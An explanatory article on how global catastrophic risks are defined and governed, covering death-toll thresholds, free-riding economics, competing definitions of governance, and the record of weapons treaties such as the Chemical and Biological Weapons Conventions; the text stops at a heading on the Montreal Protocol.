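# What counts as governance of global catastrophic risks: formal and informal mechanisms

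## Global catastrophic risks and why they need collective action

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence, and many writers add extreme climate change. Governments, scientists and companies try to reduce these risks with treaties and laws, but also with pledges, customs, laboratory procedures and expert advice. Scholars disagree about how much of this counts as governance.

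In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an early collection of essays on the subject, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) gave two reasons to study risks as different as asteroids and viruses together. First, different causes can do damage in the same way. For example, a large impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. Second, attention is scarce, and people who look at one danger at a time tend to focus on whichever is in the news, or adopt a precaution against it that makes another danger worse.

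### How bad is catastrophic?

The term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. Bostrom and Cirkovic used it loosely, for any risk that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. They counted a disaster that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe, but not one that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage. They deliberately left the threshold between these vague. By this definition, there have been many global catastrophes, including both world wars, the 1918 influenza and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

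Later writers mostly set a higher threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) set it at the death of about a tenth of the world's population or, as quoted by Gizmodo, "a comparable impact". *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) describes this 10% threshold as the most common one now, and adds that the deaths should fall within months to years. With about 8 billion people alive, 10% is about 800 million deaths. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, according to *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster-risk office, so the threshold is roughly 40 to 130 times higher. The briefing adopts the 10% figure but calls it arbitrary.

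Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, changed the threshold again, to a loss of 25% of the population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They renamed the 10% case "global decimation", on the grounds that humanity has suffered a 10% loss before but not a 25% loss.

| Threshold | Deaths in a world of 8 billion | Past events above the line |
|---|---|---|
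| 10 million deaths | 10 million | Both world wars, the 1918 influenza, COVID-19 on the higher estimates |
| 10% of the population | 800 million | The Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, on some estimates |
| 25% of the population | 2 billion | None, unless the highest figures for the Black Death are right |

The death tolls of the worst past catastrophes are uncertain. Sundaram and Mani (2025) note in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* that even the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza, 100 million deaths, was only 5.4% of the people then alive. They also say the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which is hard to believe. A HuffPost article on the 2016 report put the share nearer one in six, and the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, gives about one in three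 for Europe alone.

Moving the threshold therefore changes how much we can learn from the past. A threshold of 10 million deaths leaves plenty of cases to study, several of them recent. At 10% there are perhaps two, both plagues that struck long before bacteria were discovered. The threshold also affects the probabilities. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcanic eruption at 1 in 10,000 this century, while the volcano researchers Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilization-threatening eruption as high as 1 in 6. Sundaram and Mani present the second figure as a correction of the first, but the two figures are for different events, so both could be right.

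Some official definitions set no numerical threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, refers to incidents that could significantly harm or set back human civilization, and a 2022 United States law on the subject uses similar words. Existing institutions rarely require a minimum death toll either. For example, the treaty against biological weapons covers an attack that kills five people as well as one that kills millions.

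An existential risk is the extreme case, a risk of human extinction or of a drastic and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts as such a loss a civilization that collapses and never recovers, or one that survives permanently in some dismal form. To show why permanence should matter so much, he uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit saw the biggest difference between the two wars, because history can resume after the first, whereas most people see it between peace and the first war. Kemp and colleagues object that the standard definition is deeply ambiguous, because it depends on what humanity's potential is, which nobody has settled.

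### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Risk analysts break a risk into parts. The hazard is the direct threat, such as an eruption. Exposure is the presence of people and things in its path. Vulnerability is a weakness that makes the harm worse.

Volcanoes show why it is useful to separate hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, argued that a moderate eruption in the wrong place could cause a global catastrophe, which researchers had long assumed only the very largest eruptions could do. Busy shipping lanes and submarine cables run close together in several regions, some of them near active volcanoes. Two eruptions of the same size, one on a remote island and one beside such a bottleneck, pose the same hazard, but exposure is far greater in the second case. If traders and network operators there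 have no other route, that vulnerability can turn a regional disaster into a worldwide one.

Governments and companies can't prevent a volcanic eruption, but they can lay cables along a second route or keep larger stocks of food and fuel. Much of the work of reducing a catastrophic risk consists of unglamorous measures like these, which get less attention than the hazards do. Sundaram and Mani, drawing on a survey of existing arrangements by Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, report that rules mostly apply to particular hazards and correspond far less neatly to vulnerabilities.

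### Why countries acting alone do too little

The protection that would help a country most depends partly on what other countries do. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient to nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, pandemics, electricity grid failures and similar disasters, and found nowhere that is safe against all of them. Australia came out best, but even it would depend on continued trade and cooperation. These country findings are better read as illustrations than as a ranking, because they are based on how often each place or its favourable traits are mentioned in the literature.

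That makes safety from these risks a global public good, which benefits everyone once anyone provides it, including those who paid nothing. Suppose a network of stations that detects new pathogens early costs one country 10 and brings it benefits of 4, while the benefits to the whole world, including that country, are 100. The country would lose 6 by building the network alone, even though the world would have a net gain of 90. In an Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh writes this gap as MSB > MPB, meaning that the marginal social benefit of protection exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever pays for it.

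If 25 identical countries face the same choice and all of them act, each pays 10 and collects 4 from each of the 25 measures, or 100 in total, for a net gain of 90. A country that stays out while the other 24 act, which economists call free-riding, collects 96 and pays nothing. Staying out leaves a country 6 better off whatever the others do. If every government reasons this way, none acts and all of them end with zero.

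The arithmetic also hints at a way out. An agreement among only three of the countries already pays, since each puts in 10 and takes out 12. The trouble is that any one of the three would do better still by leaving and letting the other two carry on, which would give it 8 for nothing instead of a net 2. So the agreement needs something that makes leaving cost more than 6. (Public goods do not always go unprovided. A country large enough to capture 15 of the 100 would pay the 10 by itself, and the rest would ride free on a measure that at least exists.)

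Many of the beneficiaries are not yet born, which is a separate problem. If 95% of the benefit in the example goes to future people, a government that counts only the living sees a benefit of 0.2 for its own country and 5 for the whole world, against a cost of 10. Even a perfectly enforced treaty among all 25 governments would not fund the measure, because each would pay 10 and collect 5. As the lecture observes, future people cannot vote, bargain or sue. It is less certain how much this explains present neglect. The same lecture reports a model by the economist Charles Jones of spending against existential risk from AI. Some versions justify spending 1% of GDP a year while giving future generations no weight, and the baseline version justifies more than 8%. If those figures are roughly right, people alive today have ample reason to spend more for their own sake, and the neglect is largely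 due to free-riding and short political horizons.

Short political horizons discourage governments from reducing these risks. Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 6 over the coming century, though critics have pointed out that this estimate is subjective. Spread evenly, it comes to roughly 1 in 550 a year, or less than 1% over a four-year term of office. At that rate, a government that ignores the danger will almost certainly see no catastrophe during its term. Governments that spend money on successful prevention have no visible result to show voters.

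Societies usually correct such mistakes by trial and error. According to the lecture, about 1 house in 300 catches fire each year, which gives a city plenty of evidence for deciding how many firefighters to hire. Bostrom and Cirkovic stress that existential risks cannot be managed this way, because nobody would be left, or able, to apply the lesson. Humanity has survived hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids and eruptions, which is some evidence that these will not end it soon, but it has no comparable record with engineered viruses or advanced AI.

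Societies can learn some lessons from disasters that fall short of existential catastrophe, though experience does not guarantee that they will. SARS, the 2009 influenza pandemic, MERS, Ebola and Zika all showed what a new pathogen could do, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked protective equipment and testing capacity.

For some hazards, one careless actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. If 50 laboratories each had a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of letting a dangerous pathogen escape, and one more had a 1 in 20 chance, the total risk of an escape would be about 5.5% a year. Making the 50 careful laboratories perfect would reduce it only to 5%, because nearly all of the risk comes from the other one, which may be in a country that has signed no relevant agreement. Asteroids are the opposite case, because a single country able to deflect the object protects everybody.

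The extreme case is a technology so destructive that "a single malicious use could cause a pandemic" that kills billions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes this description from Bostrom but rejects his conclusion that such a technology would make mass surveillance necessary. Nothing of the kind has happened. The Australian lecture cites a count of 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which together killed nine people. Leigh thinks the attackers lacked the capability, and that advances in biotechnology and AI may be loosening that constraint.

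### Four kinds of mechanism

People have found four broad ways to get others to act on such risks, and each affects a different part of the calculation above.

Binding rules are obligations in treaties or legislation. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. If breaking such a rule brings sanctions or reprisals that outweigh the gain of 6 from staying out, a country does better by complying.

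Non-binding agreements are written commitments that the parties do not intend to be legally enforceable. In the 2015 Sendai Framework, for instance, United Nations member states set shared targets for reducing disaster losses and left each government to decide how to meet them. A party that breaks such an agreement mostly faces embarrassment and lost trust, which may or may not add up to more than 6.

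Norms are shared expectations about how certain kinds of actors ought to behave, and practices are the routines that people in a field follow. For example, a company that makes DNA to order is following a practice when it checks each order against known dangerous pathogens, even though no law requires it to.

Decision support informs decision-makers through monitoring, assessment, foresight, exercises and strategic analysis. Astronomers who chart the orbits of near-Earth asteroids cannot order anyone to act, but without their work no government would know whether there was an asteroid to deflect. Such work changes what governments believe about the costs and benefits of a measure, without changing the costs and benefits themselves. If a government thinks a measure that costs 10 will yield it 4, and then learns that it will yield 12, it has reason to pay for the measure even without an agreement.

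Binding rules are formal mechanisms because a treaty or statute creates them and obliges those it covers to follow them. The other three are informal because they shape behaviour without being legally binding. An informal practice can easily become formal, as when a parliament makes the screening of DNA orders a legal duty, and a treaty can set up a monitoring body whose reports are only advisory. Formal mechanisms are not necessarily strong. International law covers several of these hazards, but according to Kemp and Rhodes, the institutions behind it often lack clear means of enforcement.

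## The dispute over how wide the definition should be

Almost everyone would agree that a treaty with inspectors is governance, but definitions differ on whether informal mechanisms count. On the narrow definition, governance means that those with authority make, monitor and enforce rules, which leaves out most pledges, norms and expert reports. On the broad definition, governance is everything that steers how people collectively respond to a risk, so any of these can qualify. Published definitions do not all fit on a scale between the two, because they also differ on whether governance has to be deliberate, whether it has to work, and whether self-interest alone can be a form of it.

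### What the main definitions include

Much of the debate goes back to the older concept of an international regime, the arrangements by which states deal with one issue, such as trade or whaling. In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures that lead those involved in an issue to expect the same things of one another. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules prescribe or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint decisions. All four can be implicit, so states can have a regime without a treaty.

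Krasner's definition of a regime still excluded one-off deals and behaviour based only on short-term self-interest. He took an example of such behaviour from the political scientist Robert Jervis. Armies in Korea and other limited wars left the enemy's sanctuaries unbombed because it suited them, and they changed their behaviour when their interests changed. Members of a regime accept some general obligation, and may, for instance, give up an advantage now because they expect others to do the same later.

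The political scientist James Rosenau proposed a wider definition in *Governance, Order, and Change in World Politics* (2009), an essay first published in 1992. He separated governance from government. Both are purposeful systems of rule, but a government has formal authority and police powers behind it, while governance rests on shared goals and may have no legal basis. Governance therefore works only if most of those affected, or at least the most powerful of them, accept it. Rosenau concluded that a system that achieves nothing cannot count as governance, though it can still be a weak government.

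He also described governance as "order plus intentionality". Buyers and sellers who haggle over prices produce an orderly market without meaning to, so their haggling creates order but isn't governance. Officials who watch the market for unfair practices are governing because they intend to keep it orderly. Governance in this sense also covers conflicts between issues, which a regime does not. During the Cold War, for example, the superpowers gave arms control priority over the free movement of people. Disputes about Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union interrupted their trade talks but never their arms talks.

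The broadest well-known definition came from the Commission on Global Governance, an international group made up almost entirely of practitioners. *Our Global Neighborhood*, which the commission published in 1995, defines governance as "the sum of the many ways" in which people and institutions, public or private, "manage their common affairs". Its examples include a neighbourhood cooperative that looks after a water pipe and a stock exchange that regulates itself under government oversight. The commission also counted informal arrangements that people merely "perceive to be in their interest", which Krasner had ruled out, so the restraint in Korea is governance by its definition but not a regime by his.

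This difference matters for nuclear war. If nuclear-armed states hold back only because they fear retaliation, their restraint is self-interest and falls outside Krasner's concept of a regime, even though it may be what prevents a nuclear war. Krasner reports Jervis's observation that regimes are rare in security matters, where one side's gain tends to be the other's loss.

Risk specialists widened the definition in a different direction. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) is an independent organisation that advises governments and companies on emerging risks. Its *Risk Governance Deficits* (2009) defines risk governance as the identification, assessment, management and communication of risks. This includes all the actors, rules, conventions and processes that affect "how relevant risk information is collected, analysed and communicated", and how and by whom decisions are made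 and carried out. A volcano observatory would therefore count even if it never issued instructions. *Global Governance*, a web page from the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds work on catastrophic risks, gives a more conventional list of institutions, rules, norms and procedures that enable cooperation across borders.

Rhodes and Kemp (2024) took a broad view of governance in their survey *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, which first appeared in 2019. They wanted to find everything that existed, and feared that a narrower search would miss key components and early signs of new activity. They focused mainly on states, treaties and intergovernmental organisations, but noted that for some hazards most governance happens elsewhere.

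Even so, their section on AI uses "governance" in both senses. They call the development of high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, "ungoverned", but then say that companies' self-governance and the work of expert communities have filled the void. Both statements date from 2019, before the European Union passed its AI Act. The first is true only on the narrow definition, and the second makes sense only on the broad one. A reader who remembers only the first will come away more worried.

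### The case for a narrow definition

Critics' main complaint about the broad definition is that it excludes nothing. The political scientist Lawrence Finkelstein wrote in 1995 that global governance "appears to be virtually anything", and that people say "governance" because "we don't really know what to call what is going on". Dingwerth and Pattberg (2006) quote both remarks in *Global Governance as a Perspective on World Politics* and explain that a concept should group things that are alike. If it groups things that are essentially different, readers have to work out which meaning an author has in mind, and researchers can no longer combine findings from different studies. Giovanni Sartori, another political scientist, called this fault conceptual stretching, in which a term loses content as people apply it to more and more cases, until it hardly distinguishes between them. Offe, in the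 subtitle of his essay *Governance*, asks whether the term is an "empty signifier", a word that anyone can fill with whatever meaning they like.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether governance reduces the risk from engineered pathogens. If governance includes treaties, laboratory habits, speeches and journal articles, every country has some of it, so the researcher has no ungoverned country for comparison.

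Defenders of the broad view can answer that their definitions do exclude some things. Rosenau's, for example, excludes unintended order and arrangements that do not work. Dingwerth and Pattberg reject Finkelstein's second remark, because scholars took the term from the study of domestic politics, where it already had a meaning. They keep the wide concept and ask authors to state which sense they are using and use it consistently. Finkelstein himself also gives the narrow view little support. Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, reproduces Finkelstein's own list of what governance covers. It begins with creating and exchanging information and also includes settling disputes, adopting rules and providing disaster relief, so he is unlikely to have objected to a wide definition in itself. The complaint does succeed against anyone who treats governance as a single undivided quantity,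 but the researcher in the example could still compare countries with and without, say, a legal duty to screen DNA orders.

Counting talk as protection can also make the world look safer than it is. Rhodes and Kemp found that published statements of principle on AI mostly made vague commitments to the common good, the avoidance of harm, privacy and fairness. They could not tell whether any of the statements had much bearing on catastrophic uses, yet a minister who heard that dozens existed might feel reassured. They also cite a 2017 survey of 45 projects working towards high-level machine intelligence, of which only 15 were directly involved in safety research. Koenig-Archibugi describes a similar finding about campaign groups, from a study of the United Nations conferences of the 1990s on the environment, human rights and women. Non-governmental organisations were highly visible and had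 access to many official forums, but the study found little evidence that states had adopted their view of the problems.

Treaties can also give false comfort, because the legal form of an arrangement is a poor guide to how much protection it provides. According to Rhodes and Kemp's figures from 2019, the Chemical Weapons Convention had an organisation with about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around 70 million euros and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people and no inspections, because negotiations to create them failed in the early 2000s. Both are binding, so the narrow definition counts each as one treaty. Informal participation can matter too. Koenig-Archibugi also cites a study of 23 environmental regimes, in which states made deeper commitments where campaign groups had more access to the negotiations. That is a correlation, and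 governments that already meant to commit themselves may have been more willing to let campaigners in.

Accountability is a better argument for a narrow definition. When a state breaks a treaty, the other members can point to the article it broke and the government that must answer for it. An AI company that abandons a safety practice it set for itself may not have to explain itself to anyone. Koenig-Archibugi describes a view that global rules get their democratic legitimacy only from the elected governments that help make them. On that view, laboratories, foundations and expert networks have no mandate to steer how a global risk is handled.

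Many advocates of governance believe the opposite. According to a draft chapter from the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP, 2025), they associate governance with more public accountability and participation, at the expense of centralised authority. They may hope for this, but it does not follow from the definition. A more convincing answer is that calling something governance does not imply approval. Dingwerth and Pattberg, for example, include the mafia and mercenary armies among the new forms of authority that a global governance perspective can capture. If a handful of companies decide in practice how dangerous research proceeds, calling their decisions governance invites people to ask who checks them, which people are less likely to ask if they regard the decisions as a firm's internal business.

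Binding rules are also easier to measure. Anyone can count ratifications, inspections and budgets, though a count of ratifications shows only how many governments have made a promise. Krasner admitted that it is never easy to judge whether a norm has changed, because observed behaviour alone does not settle the matter, but he gave an example of how to do it. Spies who pose as diplomats and agents who bug embassies break the rules that protect foreign envoys, but they do so in secret, which suggests that they do not openly dispute the norm. Groups backed by Iran's government challenged the norm itself when they seized American diplomats. Researchers can therefore record how people break a norm as evidence of its strength, although this evidence is less precise than a count of ratifications.

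### The case for a broad definition

The broad definition is most useful where a hazard has few binding rules. A United Nations committee on outer space is central to the arrangements for dealing with asteroids, but scientists and engineers at national space agencies and research institutes do most of the work. Rhodes and Kemp judge that they handle detection, early warning and research on deflection reasonably well. A search confined to binding rules would miss most of this. It would find even less on cyberwarfare, where the main texts in 2019 were an agreement among six states and a manual of non-binding legal advice that only NATO members had endorsed.

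A supporter of the narrow definition could reply that "almost no binding rules" is a correct and important answer. If a country that pays for much of the asteroid work pulled out, it is unclear what would oblige the others to make up the loss, a worry that Rhodes and Kemp raise. Competent people are watching for asteroids, but very little obliges them to continue. A broad survey can record both facts if it marks which arrangements are binding.

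Binding law also often grows out of informal practice. Koenig-Archibugi cites a large study of global business regulation by John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos. In all the sectors they examined, states followed the industry's own practice more often than the industry followed the state, though the state's influence on industry was also very important. In international law, a rule that states follow consistently out of a sense of legal duty can also become binding custom. The 1925 Geneva Protocol's ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war now applies as custom even to states that never joined the later conventions.

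This argument is weaker than it may seem. An informal practice that may one day become law is worth watching, but it does not yet have the standing of law. The evidence from business is also hard to apply to catastrophic risks. Firms that trade with each other regularly want common standards for their own convenience, whereas a laboratory may have nothing to gain from a costly precaution against a disaster that would mostly harm other people. Formal and informal mechanisms also often occur together. Levy, Young and Zürn (1996) review research on regimes and treat them as mixtures of formal and informal elements, and nearly all environmental regimes include at least one formal agreement between states. Treaties also work partly through norms.

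Supporters of the broad definition also point to changes in who governs. Barnett, Pevehouse and Raustiala (2021), in *The Modes of Global Governance*, note that scholars increasingly describe a shift from organisations led by states to partnerships, networks and clubs that include private groups. Benedict (2015), in *Global Governance*, counts police forces that voluntarily share information through Interpol and private mediators who settle disputes between firms as part of global governance. The textbook *International Organizations* (2015) observes that people sometimes use "global governance" as another name for international organisations, but more often use it for something wider.

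Private actors can take part in governance without mattering as much as states. Rosenau claimed in later work that they do matter as much, but Koenig-Archibugi rejects this because power is still distributed very unevenly, in favour of states. States plainly have the advantage with nuclear weapons, which only governments possess. Their advantage is less clear with pathogens or advanced AI, where private laboratories do much of the dangerous work and can change how they do it before any government acts.

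### Research and advice as inputs

A compromise between the two positions counts pledges, norms and professional practices as governance, because they set expectations about what people should do, but treats research and advice as inputs to governance. On this view, astronomers who calculate an asteroid's orbit give governments information to act on, and governance begins when somebody decides who will act and how. People who work on AI sometimes make this distinction by using "strategy" for research into what ought to happen and "governance" for the resulting rules and institutions, though usage is loose.

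The IRGC's own work lends this view some support, although its definition includes information. The IRGC distinguishes assessing a risk (gathering and evaluating knowledge) from managing it (accepting responsibility and taking action). The two can fail separately, as they did in Britain after a new cattle disease, BSE or "mad cow disease", appeared in 1986. At first, scientists knew too little to say more than that a danger to human health was unlikely. Later the government banned feeding cattle remains to cattle and using certain offal in human food, but it delayed the feed ban by five weeks out of concern for the industry and enforced the offal ban very laxly. By September 2009 the human form of the disease had killed 165 people. Better science would have helped with the early lack of knowledge, but not with the lax enforcement.

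The same case also shows the weakness of the compromise. Officials repeatedly told the public that British beef was safe while the experts could not rule out a danger. They were using information to influence what people ate, so it would be odd to say that governance had not yet begun. Scientific assessments can also influence governments without any rule to back them. Dingwerth and Pattberg treat scientists as actors in global governance for this reason. They cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, whose reports have affected national and international policy.

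Defenders of the compromise can repair it by asking whether anyone has to respond. An inspector's report under a weapons treaty only provides information, but other members may demand an explanation under the same arrangement. Governments can ignore a think-tank paper on the same weapons, even if it is better researched. The asteroid experts fall somewhere between these two. No government has to launch a spacecraft on their advice, but their work connects to a United Nations committee that sends its recommendations to the General Assembly for discussion and approval. The test therefore counts only some expert advice as governance, and readers can't tell from a document's title whether it qualifies.

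### Three questions for any candidate

Much of the dispute arises because people use the word "governance" to cover several tests at once. Separating the tests gives three questions that supporters of any definition can answer in the same way.

The narrow definition requires that someone has accepted a legal obligation. Krasner required only a general sense of obligation, which might be unwritten. It therefore helps to note whether an obligation exists and, if so, what kind.

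**Is it meant to steer others' conduct?** This is Rosenau's test of intention. *On the Very Idea of Governance* likewise holds that governance must in principle be intentional, though not necessarily in the fullest sense. The test excludes lucky accidents, such as a recession that happens to stop a weapons programme. It would also exclude much of what the realist school of international relations regards as order. According to Koenig-Archibugi, some realists think that order between states arises as a by-product when each seeks allies for its own survival. Dingwerth and Pattberg find the test hard to apply, because countries also copy each other's policies and learn from each other without anyone planning it. A laboratory that quietly stops a dangerous experiment restrains only itself, so it does not meet the test until it asks others to stop as well.

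**Does it change conduct?** Rosenau made success part of the definition, which leaves no way to ask whether a particular piece of governance works. It is better to leave that question open and look for evidence. The political economist Susan Strange doubted there would be much. In her view, as Krasner reports it, power and national interest explain what states do, and regimes are "only too easily upset" when either changes. Krasner and most of his co-authors thought that regimes could matter under certain conditions, especially when states each pursue their own interest and all end up worse off, like the 25 free-riding countries that end up without a detection network.

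The table applies the questions to six typical cases. "Compromise" stands for the view that research and advice are only inputs.

| Case | Has anyone accepted an obligation? | Is it meant to steer others' conduct? | Does it change conduct? | Who would call it governance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected weapons ban | Yes, in law | Yes | Often, and inspectors can check | Narrow, compromise and broad |
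| Summit pledge | Yes, but not in law | Yes | Sometimes, and often nobody checks | Compromise and broad |
| Taboo on using a weapon | Yes, though it may be unwritten | Yes, when people invoke it | Possibly, but self-interest may explain the restraint | Compromise and broad |
| Scientists' moratorium | Yes, by those who join | Yes | Yes, if those who join keep to it | Compromise and broad |
| Asteroid warning | No | Partly, since it is meant to inform a decision | Only if someone able to respond does so | Broad |
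| Strategy paper nobody reads | No | Yes | No | Only those who count good intentions |

The weapons ban is the easiest case to classify, and the unread paper is nearly as easy. Its author wanted to influence governments, so it counts as governance under a definition based on intention alone. It also counts under a definition that includes creating information among the functions of governance, but not under one that requires an effect. If a minister's adviser finds the paper ten years later and builds a policy on it, the paper then meets that requirement too, even though its text is unchanged.

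The definitions disagree about the four cases in the middle. The pledge, the taboo and the moratorium fail the narrow test because their obligations are not legal, while the asteroid warning fails it because its recipients have accepted no obligation at all. Yet if an asteroid were on its way and someone could deflect it, the warning might do more to prevent a catastrophe than the other three together.

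A seventh case is a treaty that every member ignores, for which the three answers are yes, yes and no. It would count as governance under the narrow definition but not under Rosenau's. The third answer matters most to someone who wants to know how safe the world is, but it is also the hardest to obtain, because it requires estimating what the members would have done without the treaty.

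## Treaties and other binding rules

Everyone in the dispute over definitions counts treaties as governance. The open question is whether treaties work, and their record is mixed. The Montreal Protocol has almost ended production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from building the largest germ-weapons programme in history, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

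### From a promise to a change in behaviour

A treaty reduces a risk only if it changes what people do in a laboratory, a factory or a missile base. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, identified three properties that determine how closely an international arrangement resembles law. Obligation means that a rule legally binds states, so others can judge their conduct under international law. Precision means that the rule is unambiguous about what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have authorized third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules.

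Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently. For example, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. Abbott and colleagues, unlike Rosenau, left success out of their definition, so it does not settle whether states comply better with more legalized treaties. They rated the Montreal Protocol and the American-Soviet arms treaties, whose pattern New START followed. The other ratings below are based on their criteria.

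| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | High | High | High for inspections, low for disputes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | High | Low | Low |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low, though it grew later |
| New START, until February 2026 | High | High | Low |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | High, once in force | Low so far | Low |

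The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, commits its members never to develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they own. A state that has ratified it remains legally bound even if its interests change or its own statutes conflict with the convention, but it can withdraw. Most arms control agreements let a member withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. According to Abbott and colleagues, negotiators first used this clause to limit what might otherwise have looked like an unconditional right to withdraw.

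The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous listed agents, and only for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. An inspector who finds two tonnes has therefore found a violation. Because lists go out of date, the convention also bans any toxic chemical held for use as a weapon, even if it is not listed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much vaguer about disarmament. It requires members to pursue negotiations "in good faith", which makes a breach very hard to demonstrate. Governments usually choose such vagueness deliberately. A vague rule can still be stricter than a precise one. For example, a driver who normally does 50 miles an hour will slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a limit of 55.

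Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention delegated verification to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and relevant chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. A member that suspects another of hiding something can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a fruitless search would embarrass the accuser and invite a search in return. Verification has therefore been better at confirming declarations than at finding undeclared stocks or plants.

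No world police force punishes states that break the rules, but injured states may demand reparation or take proportionate measures of their own, such as suspending aid. OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights in the organisation. The UN Security Council could have gone further, but Russia, then Syria's ally, has a veto there. A penalty also has to be large enough to change a country's choice, and in the example of the detection network it had to be worth more than 6. Losing voting rights in the OPCW probably matters little to a government fighting for survival.

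The last stage is national law, which applies a treaty's rules to individuals. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, must make it a crime for people to produce nerve agents. In 2004 the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which requires all countries, whatever treaties they have joined, to prevent non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Legislatures can also make binding rules without a treaty, as the European Union and several US states have done with laws on the most capable AI systems.

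A general ban could reach a particular company through national law. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already provide a legal basis for screening DNA orders worldwide, and that members would only need to clarify that screening is part of their duties. The article considers treaties the strongest tool for this because, without them, a supplier in an unregulated country could serve customers whom all other suppliers turn away.

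### Two weapons bans, with and without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention make much the same promise as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaty provides for hardly any of the stages that should follow it. Its support unit, which Rhodes and Kemp contrasted with the chemical convention's staff of about 500, had three posts until members added a fourth in 2022. The unit organises meetings and collects reports but has no power to carry out inspections.

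The Soviet Union took advantage of the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme in violation of it. It did so while serving as one of the three governments that kept the convention's official documents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, inspectors watched eight governments destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023.

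Differences between the weapons, as well as the presence of inspectors, help explain the different records of the chemical and biological conventions. A militarily useful chemical arsenal runs to many tonnes and needs large plants. A pathogen can be regrown from a vial in equipment that also makes vaccines, so even well-funded inspectors would find it harder to tell a weapons laboratory from an innocent one. Inspectors also failed to stop Syria, which joined the chemical convention in 2013, handed over its declared stocks and then carried out further chemical attacks. The small number of deaths from biological attacks is weak evidence that the biological convention works, because attackers have mostly lacked the skill to do worse and the taboo on such weapons is older than the treaty.

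Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried for three decades to add a way of checking compliance. Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and biodefence secrets. Members are instead expected to send each other annual reports on their laboratories, but in many years about half have sent none. The convention also lets a member take a complaint to the Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected its request for an investigation.

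Later in 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda. In December 2024 they nearly set up two new bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical assistance, but did not reach the required consensus. Further sessions in 2025 did not resolve this. That September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with the help of an AI verification system. In 2026 the convention still had no inspectors, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* judged that agreement on new or wider obligations would be hard to reach in the current political climate. The working group has until the next review conference, due by the end of 2027, to finish its work.

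### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

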